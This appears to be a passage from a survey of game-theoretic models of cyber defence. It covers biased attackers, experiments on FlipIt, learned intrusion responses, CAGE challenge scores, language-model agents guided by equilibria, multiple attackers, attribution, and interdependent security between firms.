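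In the alarm game, these biases work in opposite directions. If being caught feels twice as bad to the attacker as its payoff of −1, an alarm rate of 5/7 is enough to deter him, instead of 5/6. But if his only bias is to treat a one-in-six chance of success as one in four, he attacks even at a rate of 5/6. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the fear of loss has the larger effect, and a rate of about 0.70 deters him. Those values came from people choosing between gambles for money, so a company that lowered its alarm rate because of them would be taking a risk. Researchers have also applied prospect theory to FlipIt, and Collins and colleagues include such work in their sample.

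Whether an unexpectedly irrational attacker hurts the defender depends on the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, if the defender uses the minimax strategy, the attacker cannot raise the expected loss above the value of the game, and his mistakes may reduce that loss. In the three-server game, for example, an attacker who chose the print server would gain less than he could expect from either of the other two servers.

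The defender can sometimes gain more by exploiting the attacker's mistake, but only by giving up the guarantee. If an attacker kept choosing the mail server, the analyst could watch only that server. But the attacker might be pretending to be predictable so he could take the database.

In a general-sum game, an irrational attacker can hurt both himself and the defender. In the alarm game, the company loses more than in equilibrium if he attacks every time and less if he never attacks. The danger is greater in the honeypot game, where the company relies on deterrence. An attacker who ignored the risk and attacked all 31 machines would lose 4 in total, but the company's loss would rise from 21 to 45.5.

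## Tests with people, simulated networks and AI agents

Researchers have tried out strategies from two-player models on volunteers, on artificial networks and on AI agents. Such trials can help to answer three different questions:

- Does the advice help, so that a player who follows it does better than one who doesn't?
- Do opponents play the equilibrium?
- Was the game the right one, with the actions, payoffs and information that real attackers and defenders have?

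The answers can differ. For example, a company that raises the alarm five times in six may suffer fewer break-ins even if its attackers have never calculated a strategy. Two programs can also reach the exact equilibrium of a game that leaves out the most important attack.

### People playing FlipIt

In *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, Nochenson and Grossklags (2013) had 310 people play FlipIt, the game of stealthy takeovers, against a computer. They recruited the players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person played a practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds. The computer moved at a fixed interval of one to five seconds and never adapted. A move cost as much as one second of control earned.

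The players' bonus depended on how far they were ahead of the computer, with 10 cents for a tied round. This changes the original game slightly by making each second of control count twice, since the player gains it and the computer loses it. A move is therefore worthwhile if it wins more than half a second, rather than more than a full second.

The best response is to move immediately after each of the computer's moves. Both sides then pay about the same for their moves, and the player is in control almost all the time. This would earn about 30 cents per round, or $1.50 in total, compared with 50 cents for five ties. The average bonus was 58 cents, so the average player got less than a tenth of the possible gain over a tie. (The separate averages for men and women imply a figure closer to 55 cents.)

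Lack of information explains little of this shortfall. Nochenson and Grossklags told one group that the computer moved periodically, how often it moved and when it would first move, which is all a player needs to work out the best response. These players earned only about 1.4 cents more per round than those who knew nothing about the computer's strategy. Players who knew only that the computer moved periodically did just as well. The main difficulty was probably timing a click to a fraction of a second. Nochenson and Grossklags expected people to almost always find the best response in longer games, but didn't test this.

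Grossklags and Reitter (2014), in *How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game of Timing*, added a second experiment in which players could not see the history of the round. Across both experiments, with 456 people, players earned about 2 cents less per round without the history. They also improved with practice, by about 0.4 cents per round for a 30-year-old. Grossklags and Reitter report an improvement of about 2 cents per round, but that figure leaves out a term in their regression that reduces the improvement with age.

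These experiments show how well people respond to a simple opponent under time pressure. They can't show whether two people would reach an equilibrium, because the computer kept to its schedule whatever the player did. They also don't show whether FlipIt is a good model of break-ins.

An experiment from outside security gives more evidence about equilibrium play. In 1995, the economist Rosemarie Nagel asked people to pick a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone is fully rational and expects the others to be, they all pick 0. The winning number was 22, so a player who chose the equilibrium number, 0, would have lost.

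### Simulated attacks based on real incidents

In *Game Theory with Learning for Cyber Security Monitoring*, Chung (2015) used Nagel's result to argue that defenders should learn from their opponents' behaviour instead of assuming they are rational. Chung's model is based on incidents at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In a typical incident, an intruder logged in with stolen credentials, downloaded a malicious program and ran it. The centre received about 140 alerts a day, most of them false, and discovered at least half of its incidents only after the damage was done. In the model, the defender sees each download but recognises only well-known malicious programs, and has to decide whether to respond before the program runs.

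Chung simulated three defenders. The first knew the whole game and calculated its strategy as in an ordinary stochastic game. The second used minimax Q-learning, which learns from experience but prepares for the most harmful action the attacker could take. The third used naive Q-learning, which learns only from the defender's own actions and rewards. Each defender faced an attacker that chose actions at random and three attackers that each used one of these methods.

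The stochastic-game defender did best on average, and its results hardly depended on the attacker. Against the random attacker, however, naive Q-learning did better. It also did better than minimax Q-learning, although it had less information. Chung presents these results mainly as shades on a heat map, so the size of the differences is hard to tell. Chung concludes that naive Q-learning also performs well against attackers who probe and learn, but names only the random attacker as a case where it beat the stochastic-game strategy.

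The defenders' final strategies suggest a drawback of naive Q-learning. Against an attacker who played the stochastic-game strategy, the stochastic-game defender mixed two actions in each state, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The naive learner settled on a single action in each state. Such predictability does no harm against an attacker who never adapts, but an attacker who noticed the pattern could exploit it, like the one in the study by Arslantas and colleagues who could predict a Q-learning defender.

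In the simulation, the equilibrium advice helped against strategic attackers but was not the best advice against a random one. A defender would need to know the kind of attacker to choose between the methods, but the simulation can't show which kind the centre faced. The attack steps came from real incidents, but the payoffs came from expert judgement and the attackers' decisions from Chung's algorithms.

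### A learned defence on an emulated network

A simulator usually generates alerts from a formula. An emulated network runs real software on virtual machines, so its alerts come from actual traffic. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) learned strategies in a simulator and then tested them on an emulated network with 31 devices, artificial customers and Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system.

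The game is zero-sum and is about timing. The attacker decides when to break in and when to leave, and sees everything, including the defender's alerts and past actions. The defender sees only the alerts and must use its seven countermeasures in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking all outside traffic.

Hammar and Stadler proved that the defender has a best response based on thresholds if higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion. The defender takes the next countermeasure once its estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold, and the threshold for the last countermeasure is at least as high as any other. A learning program therefore has to find seven numbers instead of a separate plan for every possible history of alerts.

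Hammar and Stadler fitted the simulator's alerts to measurements from 23,000 30-second time steps on the emulated network. In the simulator, an attacking program and a defending program took turns learning best responses to each other's past strategies. A training run took about five hours. The researchers then compared the learned defence with two fixed rules.

| Defence | Average length of an intrusion | Customer traffic blocked |
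|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | 2 steps | Slightly more than the Snort rule |
| Act once Snort has dropped 100 packets | 3 steps | Least |
| Act on any alert | Close to 0 | Most |

The learned strategy shortened the average intrusion by about half a minute compared with the Snort rule. The rule of acting on any alert looks best in the second column only because it tended to use all seven countermeasures before an intrusion began, which also shut out the customers. As the attacker improved his timing, both fixed rules did worse and the learned strategy did better.

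This is fairly good evidence that the advice helps against an attacker who adapts, at least compared with these two rules. A better-tuned rule might have narrowed the gap. Hammar and Stadler also measured how much the two sides could still gain by changing their strategies, a check missing from Lanier and Vorobeychik's experiments. The gain was small, so the programs were close to an equilibrium. But the training method is designed to produce that result, so it does not show that human attackers would play that way.

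The strategies worked almost as well on the emulated network as in the simulator, which supports the game's model of the alerts. This result provides less support for the model of the attacker, who chooses only when to start and stop and, in between, runs commands picked at random from a fixed list. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not try the strategies on a live network.

### The CAGE challenges

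The CAGE challenges are public contests in which researchers submit programs to defend a simulated network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the organisers rank the programs by the total reward they earn for removing attackers and keeping services available. The second challenge has 13 machines in three zones and two attackers. One attacker partly knows the network in advance and takes the shortest route to the target. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses this attacker in its experiments. The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, has a larger network and a team of defending agents that share one reward.

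Many entries use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy by trial and error. The attacker follows a script with fixed probabilities, so a high score means that the defender has learned to respond well to that script, not that it has found an equilibrium. This training has the same weakness as the fixed-risk method for tuning alarms, since both assume that the attacker won't change its behavior.

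Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined this weakness in the two leading defenders with published code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They reproduced the published scores, then changed the probabilities in the script so that the attacker returned more often to machines it already controlled and spent more of its time there disrupting services. They chose the new probabilities by hand, without searching for the most harmful ones.

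| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | Score against the changed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −842.76 |

*Trident* (2026) tuned attackers to beat learned defenders. Across four CAGE 4 defenders, losses rose by an average of 628%, with a range of 138% to 930%.

A more harmful attacker would increase any defender's losses, so these figures alone don't prove that the defenders responded badly. Rice and colleagues also tested a simple rule that used information about which machines the attacker controlled to order the defending agents to restore them. The rule recovered 67% of the extra loss caused by the changed attacker when added to KEEP, and 59% when added to H-MARL Expert. Much of the extra loss was therefore avoidable, but only with information that a real defender would not have.

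The scores also depend on details of the simulator. It discards orders to an agent that is busy with an earlier action, but still deducts one point if the order was to restore a machine. When the rule gave orders without waiting for agents to be free, it recovered only 14% of H-MARL Expert's extra loss instead of 59%. The penalty for restoring machines makes up 41% of KEEP's loss in the standard test, although the challenge's published reward tables don't list it.

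Small differences in rank also mean little, because two runs of the same strategy on the same set of simulated networks differed by up to 14.9 points, while less than 5 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its training program, its average scores ranged from −317 to −190.

CAGE scores thus show whether a defence helps against a particular scripted attacker. Because the attacker follows a script, the scores can't be used to test whether opponents play an equilibrium. They also depend on details such as the penalty for restoring a machine, which is a reason to doubt that the game matches a real network. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning to respond to attacks on a working network.

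### Language-model agents with an equilibrium to follow

A language model can also choose an agent's actions, and *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* tried such agents in CAGE 4 alongside ones trained by reinforcement learning. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, at the security company Alias Robotics and Johannes Kepler University Linz, instead gave language-model agents advice from a game. Their system repeats four steps:

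1. A language model reads the agent's log and draws an attack graph.
2. A program calculates an equilibrium of Cut-the-Rope, the game of inspecting points on an attacker's path.
3. The system turns the result into a short written summary, using either fixed rules or a language model.
4. The agent receives the summary as part of its standing instructions and continues its work.

In five security exercises, language models drew reasonably good graphs in less than a minute each, while human experts took 30 to 90 minutes. The models' graphs included 70% to 90% of the points in the experts' graphs. This comparison partly tests whether the game was the right one, but it covers only the shape of the graph.

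The numbers on the graph are harder to defend. The original game uses probabilities of success along each path, which a log doesn't contain. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues replaced them with a score for the effort needed to reach the next vulnerable point:

score = w₁(1 − (m − 1)/(J − 1)) + w₂(1 − t/T) + w₃(1 − c/C)

Here m, t and c are the messages, units of text and computing cost that the agent needed to reach the vulnerable point. J, T and C are the totals for the whole log, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. In a log of 101 messages, a vulnerable point that takes 51 messages to reach gets 0.5 on the first part of the score, and one that takes a single message gets 1. A high score therefore means little effort, although the paper states the opposite when it explains the formula.

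The score measures how much work one agent did, not how likely an attack is to succeed. An agent that wrote longer messages would make the same weakness look harder to reach. In one of the paper's examples, the program calculates that an attacker can guarantee a 3.5% probability of success, but a defender should not treat this as a forecast.

To test the advice, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had an attacking agent try to break into a practice machine within 40 minutes. They report in the abstract that adding the summary raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9% over 44 runs. The detailed results show that this was not a comparison with unguided agents.

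| Advice to the agent | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Equilibrium, summary written by fixed rules | 3 of 15 | 20.0% |
| Equilibrium, summary written by a language model | 6 of 14 | 42.9% |

The agents that scored 20.0% and 42.9% all received an equilibrium, so the difference between them can only show the effect of how the summary was written. Even that effect is uncertain, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four if the two kinds of summary were equally useful. A difference at least as large as the one between no advice and the best summary would occur by chance about one time in nine if the advice had no effect.

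The experiment can't show whether the equilibrium helped, because no group received a summary of the attack graph without the equilibrium. Agents given both in the plainer summary had only one more success than agents given no advice. These runs also had no defender. In the Cut-the-Rope equilibrium, an attacker varies his route to avoid inspections, but when nobody is inspecting he should take the easiest route. If the improvement is real, it more likely came from giving the agent a clearer picture of its own progress than from the game theory.

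Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran matches between teams, each with an attacking and a defending agent. All the agents used the same language model. The table shows how often teams with different kinds of advice won and lost against an unguided team in two easy exercises. The remaining matches were ties.

| Who received advice | First exercise: won / lost | Second exercise: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
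| Attacker only | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 23.8% |
| Defender only | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25.0% / 15.0% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% |
| Both, with a shared graph and shared context | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% |

Advice to the attacker alone did not help against an opponent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that the guided attacker kept following a recommended route after it had stopped working. Advice to the defender looks more promising, since teams with an advised defender won more often than they lost in both exercises. But the samples are small. The paper reports 25 matches for each pairing, although its percentages fit totals of about 20. The best result for defender-only advice corresponds to 12 wins and 6 losses, and two equal teams would split at least that unevenly about one time in four.

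According to the abstract, the teams with a shared graph beat the unguided team by roughly two to one. That ratio comes from the second exercise, and the result in the first was nearly even. The two agents on each of these teams also shared everything they had seen and done, unlike the unguided team's agents. Sharing that information could have helped them even without an equilibrium to guide them, so a fair test would need an unguided team whose agents share it too.

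## When there is more than one attacker

Several attackers can target a server at once, but most models include only one. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) derives formulas for any number of assets but keeps a single attacker, who plays the best response to the defender's strategy.

The usual justification for modeling several attackers as one player is that attackers who cooperate act as one. This holds under three conditions. The attackers must want the same outcome, or divide their gains so that each has a reason to follow a common plan. They must share what they know. The single player in the model must have all their resources, including the ability to attack in several places at once. A model that replaces five cooperating attackers with one who can make only one attack does not meet the third condition.

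### When merging is harmless

Merging attackers into one player sometimes works even when they don't cooperate. Suppose the company in the alarm game faces n identical attackers who choose independently. Each gains 5 from a breach and loses 1 if an alarm stops him. One alarm stops them all, and the company loses 5 from a breach however many attackers get in.

Attacking still brings each attacker 5 − 6q on average, so the alarm rate remains 5/6. The company is indifferent when the chance that at least one of them attacks is 1/5. If each attacks with probability a, the chance that nobody attacks is (1 − a)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

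a = 1 − 0.8^(1/n).

Each attacker attacks 10.6% of the time when there are two attackers and 2.2% of the time when there are ten. The company's payoff is −1 in every case, and it doesn't need to know the number of attackers, n, to choose its alarm rate. The payoff would also stay at −1 if the company lost a separate 5 to each successful attacker, and each attacker would then attack with probability 1/(5n).

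*A Game Theoretical Framework on Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks* (Chen and Leneutre, 2009) extends a game with one attacker and one defender to several on each side. An attacker gains the target's worth, w, if his attack goes undetected and loses w if it is detected. Either way, he also spends a fraction c of w on the attack. If the defenders watch the target with probability q and detect a fraction α of the attacks made while they are watching, his payoff is w(1 − 2αq − c). This is zero at q = (1 − c)/(2α), which doesn't depend on the number of attackers. With α = 0.9 and c = 0.01, q is 0.55, so ten targets need 5.5 units of monitoring, or six defenders who can each watch one target at a time.

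Chen and Leneutre get this result by assuming that the attackers cooperate, have enough resources to attack every target, and gain nothing extra when two of them attack the same target. These assumptions make the attackers act almost as one player, so the result cannot show that merging attackers is harmless in general. Chen and Leneutre call the third assumption a simplification and consider it reasonable when a second attack neither raises the chance of success nor lowers the cost.

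*Connected Subgraph Defense Games* (Akrida, Deligkas and colleagues, 2019) contains a more surprising result, because it doesn't require cooperation. Each of k attackers picks a machine in a network, and the defender scans a connected group of λ machines. An attacker wants to avoid the scan, and the defender wants to catch as many attackers as possible. The defence ratio is k divided by the average number caught, so a lower ratio is better for the defender.

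Let p\* be the highest scan probability that the defender can guarantee every machine at once. In equilibrium, all attackers choose machines that the defender scans with exactly this probability. With k attackers, the defender catches kp\* of them on average, and the defence ratio is 1/p\*, which depends on the network's layout but not on k. If 12 machines form a ring and the defender scans three adjacent machines at a time, p\* is 1/4 and the ratio is 4. If 11 machines instead connect only to a central twelfth, every scan has to include the centre and can cover only two of the others, so p\* is 2/11 and the ratio is 5.5.

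Akrida and colleagues also proved that the equilibria are the same whether the attackers act separately or follow a common leader. The proof works because the defender's payoff is a sum with one term for each attacker, and no attacker's payoff depends on what the others do.

Coordination between attackers can matter when the defender's loss is not the sum of the losses from each attacker. Suppose the company with the ring of machines suffers the same loss whether one attacker escapes or several do. A single attacker escapes with probability 3/4. If two attackers choose machines independently and at random, at least one escapes with probability 15/16. If they agree to attack opposite sides of the ring, no scan can cover both, so at least one always escapes. Coordination therefore raises the company's expected loss, even though the average number of attackers caught stays the same.

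### Attackers who want different things

In the alarm game, merging can also fail when the attackers have different payoffs. Suppose the first attacker gains 5 from a breach, the second gains 1, and each loses 1 if an alarm stops him. If the alarm rate is q, the second attacker expects 1 − 2q from attacking, so a rate of 1/2 makes him indifferent. At that rate the first attacker gains 2 on average, so he always attacks. The table shows the results of setting the alarm rate for different single attackers when both are present.

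| Attacker the company plans for | Alarm rate | Stronger attacker | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker one, who gains 1 | 1/2 | Always attacks | −3 |
| An average one, who would gain 3 | 3/4 | Always attacks | −2 |
| The stronger one, who gains 5 | 5/6 | Attacks 1/5 of the time | −1 |

The company can still treat the two attackers as one here, as long as it models the stronger one. An average attacker is a poor substitute because neither real attacker behaves that way.

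A Bayesian game with two attacker types does not solve this problem. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, mention games with several attackers and games with several attacker types together, as a well-studied area. But a game with types usually draws one attacker at random. If that attacker is the stronger type one time in ten, an alarm rate of 1/2 is correct. The stronger type always attacks and the weaker type attacks one time in nine, so attacks occur in 1/5 of rounds, and the company's payoff is −1. If both attackers are present in every round, the same alarm rate gives a payoff of −3.

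Attackers may also want different targets. *A Study on a Sequential One-Defender-N-Attacker Game* (Xu and Zhuang, 2019) calls such attackers "unmergeable" and objects that researchers often combine all attackers into one who chooses whether to attack, where, and how much to invest. This can lead to the wrong investment in defence if the attackers have very different interests. The paper's model is about governments, but the problem also arises for the company with its one analyst and two servers, worth 10 and 4.

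Suppose one attacker wants only the database, another wants only the mail server, and both attack every day. A plan designed for one attacker has the analyst watch the database with probability 5/7, which limits the average loss to 20/7. Against both attackers, the company loses an average of 20/7 on each server, or about 5.7 in total. It would lose only 4 if the analyst always watched the database and left the mail server unprotected.

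### More attacks than the defender can handle

So far, one alarm has stopped every attacker. Suppose instead that the company can handle only one incident at a time and faces two identical attackers, each of whom gains 5 from a breach. If both attack and the company raises the alarm, it stops one of them at random and the other gets in. The company still loses 5 in total, whether one attacker gets in or both.

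If the other attacker attacks with probability a, attacking now brings 5 − 6q + 3aq. The last term is new, and it means that each attacker gains more from attacking when the other is more likely to attack. The game has three equilibria in which both attackers behave alike:

| Each attacker attacks | Alarm rate | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 11% of the time | 88% | −1.06 |
| One time in three | Always | −1.56 |
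| Always | Never | −5 |

In the last equilibrium, the company doesn't use an alarm, because it would cost 1 and stop only one attacker, while the other would do the same damage anyway. The attackers can reach this outcome without cooperating or even communicating, as long as each expects the other to attack.

If the company keeps the alarm rate of 5/6 from the two-player game, attacking is profitable for each attacker whenever there is any chance that the other will attack. If both attack, the company pays for the alarms and suffers a breach every round, for a loss of 5.83. Raising the alarm every time is safer, because each attacker then waits unless he thinks the other will attack more than a third of the time. But no alarm rate rules out both attacking.

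Economists have found the same pattern in models of crime waves, which *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) summarises. More crime strains the police, which makes further crime more attractive. A network defender's scarce resource is often the time of the staff who investigate alerts. A burst of crude attacks can use up that time and help an unrelated, skilled intruder go unnoticed.

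### Rivals, partners and free riders

Attackers can also compete for the same prize. Suppose a company and its attackers fight for control of servers worth 36, and each gets a share of the servers equal to its share of the total spending. Against one attacker, each side spends 9 in equilibrium and controls half the servers, so the company's payoff is 18 − 9 = 9. Against two rival attackers with the same costs, each of the three spends 8 and controls a third, so the company's payoff is 12 − 8 = 4.

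If the two rivals merged and shared the proceeds, they would behave like the single attacker. Their joint payoff would rise from 8 to 9, and the company's would rise from 4 to 9. Cooperation between attackers therefore helps the defender in this game, because the attackers no longer spend money to outdo each other. This applies to something that only one party can control at a time, such as a server used to send spam, but not to stolen data, which any number of thieves can copy.

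A strong attacker can also lead others to withdraw by taking so much of the asset that too little is left for them (Hausken and Bier, 2011, *Defending against multiple different attackers*). In the example, the company and the first attacker together spend 18, so a second attacker's first unit of effort would gain him 36/18 = 2. If a unit of effort costs him 2 or more, he stays out, and the two-player model gives the right answer.

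Wu, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal defence-attack strategies between one defender and two attackers*, also found that a strong attacker can drive out a weaker one. They solved their game twice, once with attackers who maximise their combined payoff and once with attackers who each maximise their own. Modellers who are unsure whether attackers cooperate could likewise solve their game both ways to check whether the advice to the defender changes.

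Hackers often partly cooperate and partly compete. *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Attackers* (Hausken, 2015) models two hackers who attack the same firm and can share information about its weaknesses. Each wants to receive information, but sharing it helps a competitor. In the model, a hacker who attacks more also shares more. But when one hacker shares more, the other attacks less, so the firm can't assume that sharing will make both attack more.

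Hausken (2017) later modelled two firms and two hackers in *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers*, and found that hackers switch from attacking to sharing information when attacks are expensive or defence is cheap. The weaker hacker receives less information than the stronger one. A single attacker has nobody to share with, so a two-player model would show the drop in attacks as a success but leave out the growth in what the hackers know.

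Attackers may also leave the work to someone else. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) studies a group of attackers whose success depends only on the best effort among them, as when one break-in is enough for the whole group. In equilibrium, only one attacker is active and the others free-ride. This seems to favour the two-player model, although the active attacker need not be the one who values the target most. A defender who plans for the attacker who values it most may therefore be preparing for one who is inactive.

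### Working out who attacked

A defender sees events on the network, such as failed logins or strange traffic, and has to infer who caused them. The attacker's identity matters when the response targets someone in particular, such as when a company blocks a customer's account or a government retaliates against another state, but not in the alarm game, where an alarm stops any attacker.

Baliga and co-authors model a defender and n possible attackers, one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender receives an unreliable signal of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. It gains from retaliating against the right attacker and loses from retaliating against the wrong one. The attackers do not directly affect each other's payoffs.

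The attackers still affect each other through the defender's suspicions. Suppose attackers A and B get equally many opportunities, and each attacks at one in ten. After an attack, the defender sees evidence that is twice as likely if B did it as if A did, so the probability that B did it is 2/3. If A starts attacking at two opportunities in ten, the same evidence gives B a probability of only 1/2. A defender who retaliates only when at least 60% sure would no longer retaliate against B, so B can attack more often too. If B does, the defender will suspect A less.

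Attackers have hidden behind others in practice. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics and used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. Defenders also misidentify attackers when no one is trying to deceive them. In 1998, US investigators initially attributed a series of break-ins at the Department of Defense to Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

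Baliga and colleagues found that better attribution does not always improve deterrence. Reducing false alarms helps, as does detecting more attacks without changing how well the defender can identify the attacker. But detecting more attacks of uncertain origin can weaken deterrence. Suppose a new sensor picks up attacks by attacker A that used to go unnoticed, but can't distinguish them from attacks by attacker B. Each alert is then weaker evidence against B, and the defender may stop responding to B without becoming sure enough to respond to A.

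If the defender can commit to a policy in advance, the best policy may be to retaliate less after the most ambiguous attacks. Any increase in retaliation should fall on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. These results are about states, and most companies can't retaliate against an attacker. The mechanism could still apply to a company that blocks accounts, since wrongly blocking a customer harms the company and a very active attacker draws suspicion away from a quieter one.

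Uncertain attribution can also appear in a game with one attacker. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender who can signal an ability to retaliate but can't reliably tell who attacked. In some equilibria, the signals deter the attacker. However, a one-attacker model can't include the effect that Baliga and colleagues describe, because there is no second attacker who could be blamed instead.

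### When the number of attackers is unknown

A defender may not know how many attackers there are. Collins and colleagues point out that one attacker can control many internet addresses, so frequent attacks from different addresses may come from one person or several. Yet in all the models they examined, each player knows the number and identities of the others.

The proposal to include several possible games in one model also applies to the set of players. For example, the defender might know that it faces either attacker A alone or both A and B, but not which.

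Suppose a company has just removed an intruder from its network. A further search would cost 1 and, if there is a second intruder, prevent a breach that would cost 5. In a model with one attacker, the search is a waste of money because there is nobody left to find. In a model that allows for either one or two attackers, the company should search if the probability of a second intruder is above 1/5. If it can't estimate the probability, searching is the more cautious choice, because an unnecessary search wastes 1, while failing to search when there is a second intruder costs 4 more than searching.

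The proposal is easy to apply in this example because only one decision depends on the player set. With ten known hacking groups, there are 1,023 possible sets of attackers, and the defender would need some way to tell them apart. Two attacks at the same moment are weak evidence of two attackers if one person can launch both. Different tools or working hours are better evidence, but an attacker can fake those too. For now, the proposal is more useful for checking a plan than for calculating one. The defender can ask whether the plan would change if there were one more attacker.

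### Planning for a single worst-case attacker

Defenders could avoid these complications by planning for one attacker who is as dangerous as all the real ones together. The argument is that a single leader could order the attackers to do anything they might do independently. A defence that keeps the average loss below some limit against every combination of attacks also does so against attackers who never communicate. Khakpour and Parker reason similarly when they assume an attacker who sees everything.

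This argument is sound, but it applies only to an attacker who can use every combination of attacks and cares only about damage. The plan for the two servers failed because it covered only one attack at a time. If the worst-case attacker can hit both servers, the calculation gives the right answer, which is to watch the database all the time.

Merging the attackers into one player with their combined payoff does not produce a worst-case attacker either. In the contest for servers worth 36, the merged attacker spends less because it has no rival, and the company expects a payoff of 9, compared with 4 against two rival attackers.

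Planning for the worst case can be too cautious, even when the worst case is defined correctly. When the company can handle only one incident at a time, the worst case is that both attackers always attack. An alarm is then useless, so the company limits its worst loss by never raising one. But independent attackers who see that there are no alarms will attack every time, so this plan brings about the worst case, and the company loses 5 per round. Always raising the alarm would reduce the loss to 1 if both attackers stayed away, but increase it to 6 if both attacked anyway.

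Modelling several attackers as one is wrong when the defence depends on blocking or punishing the right party. If there is only one attacker, however powerful, the defender knows whom to blame for every real attack, so the model leaves out the possibility of blaming the wrong attacker.

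## When there is more than one defender

Almost every game so far has had one defender, who decides how to protect the whole network and bears all the losses. Few real networks work this way. One department may put off updating a server to avoid an interruption, although a break-in through that server would mostly hurt another department. A software maker decides how thoroughly to test its code, but its customers suffer most of the damage from any flaws. A network operator could filter out attack traffic that harms only other people's servers. Suppliers with access to a company's systems decide how carefully to guard their passwords, and users choose passwords that protect their employer's data. A model with one defender assumes that all these people act together and care about the total loss.

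### Two firms that can infect each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies firms whose safety depends partly on each other's precautions. Its main example is an airline that can screen its own passengers' bags but not those transferred from other airlines. It describes a similar problem in computer networks, where a hacker who gets into one machine can often reach the rest from inside.

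Suppose two firms have connected networks, and each can buy protection for 35. An unprotected firm suffers a direct breach with probability 0.4 and passes a breach on to its partner with probability 0.25. Protection prevents direct breaches but not those that arrive through the partner's trusted connection. A firm that suffers a breach loses 100, and a second breach adds no further loss. The table gives the expected losses, with firm A's first.

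| | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | 35, 35 | 60, 40 |
| **A does not protect** | 40, 60 | 55, 55 |

The 60 is the price of protection plus an expected loss of 25 from the partner. The 55 is an expected loss of 40 from a direct breach, plus 0.6 × 25 = 15 from the partner when there is no direct breach.

If B protects, A does better to protect too, losing 35 instead of 40. If B doesn't, A does better not to, losing 55 instead of 60. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both firms protect and one where neither does, and each firm loses 20 more in the second. A single owner of both firms would protect both, because the total loss is 70 with both protected, 100 with one and 110 with neither.

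Protection is worth less to a firm when its partner is unprotected, because a breach can still spread from the partner. With a direct breach probability p, a contagion probability q and a loss L, protection saves a firm pL if its partner is protected and only pL(1 − q) if not. A single owner of both firms would also count the harm that a breach at one does to the other, and would protect both as long as the price c for each is below pL + (1 − p)qL. In the example, these three amounts are 40, 30 and 55.

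| Price of protection per firm | Two separate firms | Single owner |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Both protect | Protects both |
| 30 to 40 | Both protect or neither does | Protects both |
| 40 to 55 | Neither protects | Protects both |
| Above 55 | Neither protects | Protects neither |

Between 30 and 40, the firms have a coordination problem, which they could solve if each were confident that the other would protect. Between 40 and 55, each firm would gain by dropping its own protection even if the other kept to an agreement to protect, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

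The firms may also face different prices. If protection costs A 45 and B 25, B protects itself and A doesn't. B's average cost is then 50, of which 25 is for protection and 25 is from losses caused by A's lack of protection. A single owner would protect both firms, reducing their combined average cost from 90 to 70.

### Larger networks

In a network where one infected machine can reach all the others, each unprotected partner multiplies the value of protection by 1 − q. A firm with k unprotected partners buys protection only if it costs less than pL(1 − q)ᵏ. With the numbers above, this limit is 30 for one unprotected partner but only 3 for nine. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with airlines, where a bomb can explode only once and a dangerous bag is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are more of them. With the same numbers, an airline would pay up to about 31 for screening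 even if very many other airlines did not screen.

A group of firms can sometimes tip the rest into protecting themselves. Suppose protection costs 20 in a network of ten firms. A firm then buys it when at most two others are unprotected. If nobody is protected, persuading six firms to buy protection leaves the other four unprotected, but persuading a seventh leads the last three to buy it too. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) proved in *Modeling interdependent risks* that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest to persuade.

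These models treat the chance of a breach as fixed, so they leave out how hackers respond, as the firms did when they tuned their alarms. This assumption is reasonable for a virus that spreads at random, but not for an intruder who looks for the unprotected firm.

### Adding an attacker

*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds an attacker who chooses where to strike and wants to cause as much damage as possible. He can attack at most one site at a time, and the attack can spread only to that site's direct neighbours. Without the one-site limit, he could choose among 2ⁿ combinations of targets in a network of n sites, which Chan and colleagues consider unrealistic and too many to compute. They also say that several attackers can be treated as one, but this is only sometimes true, as the previous section showed.

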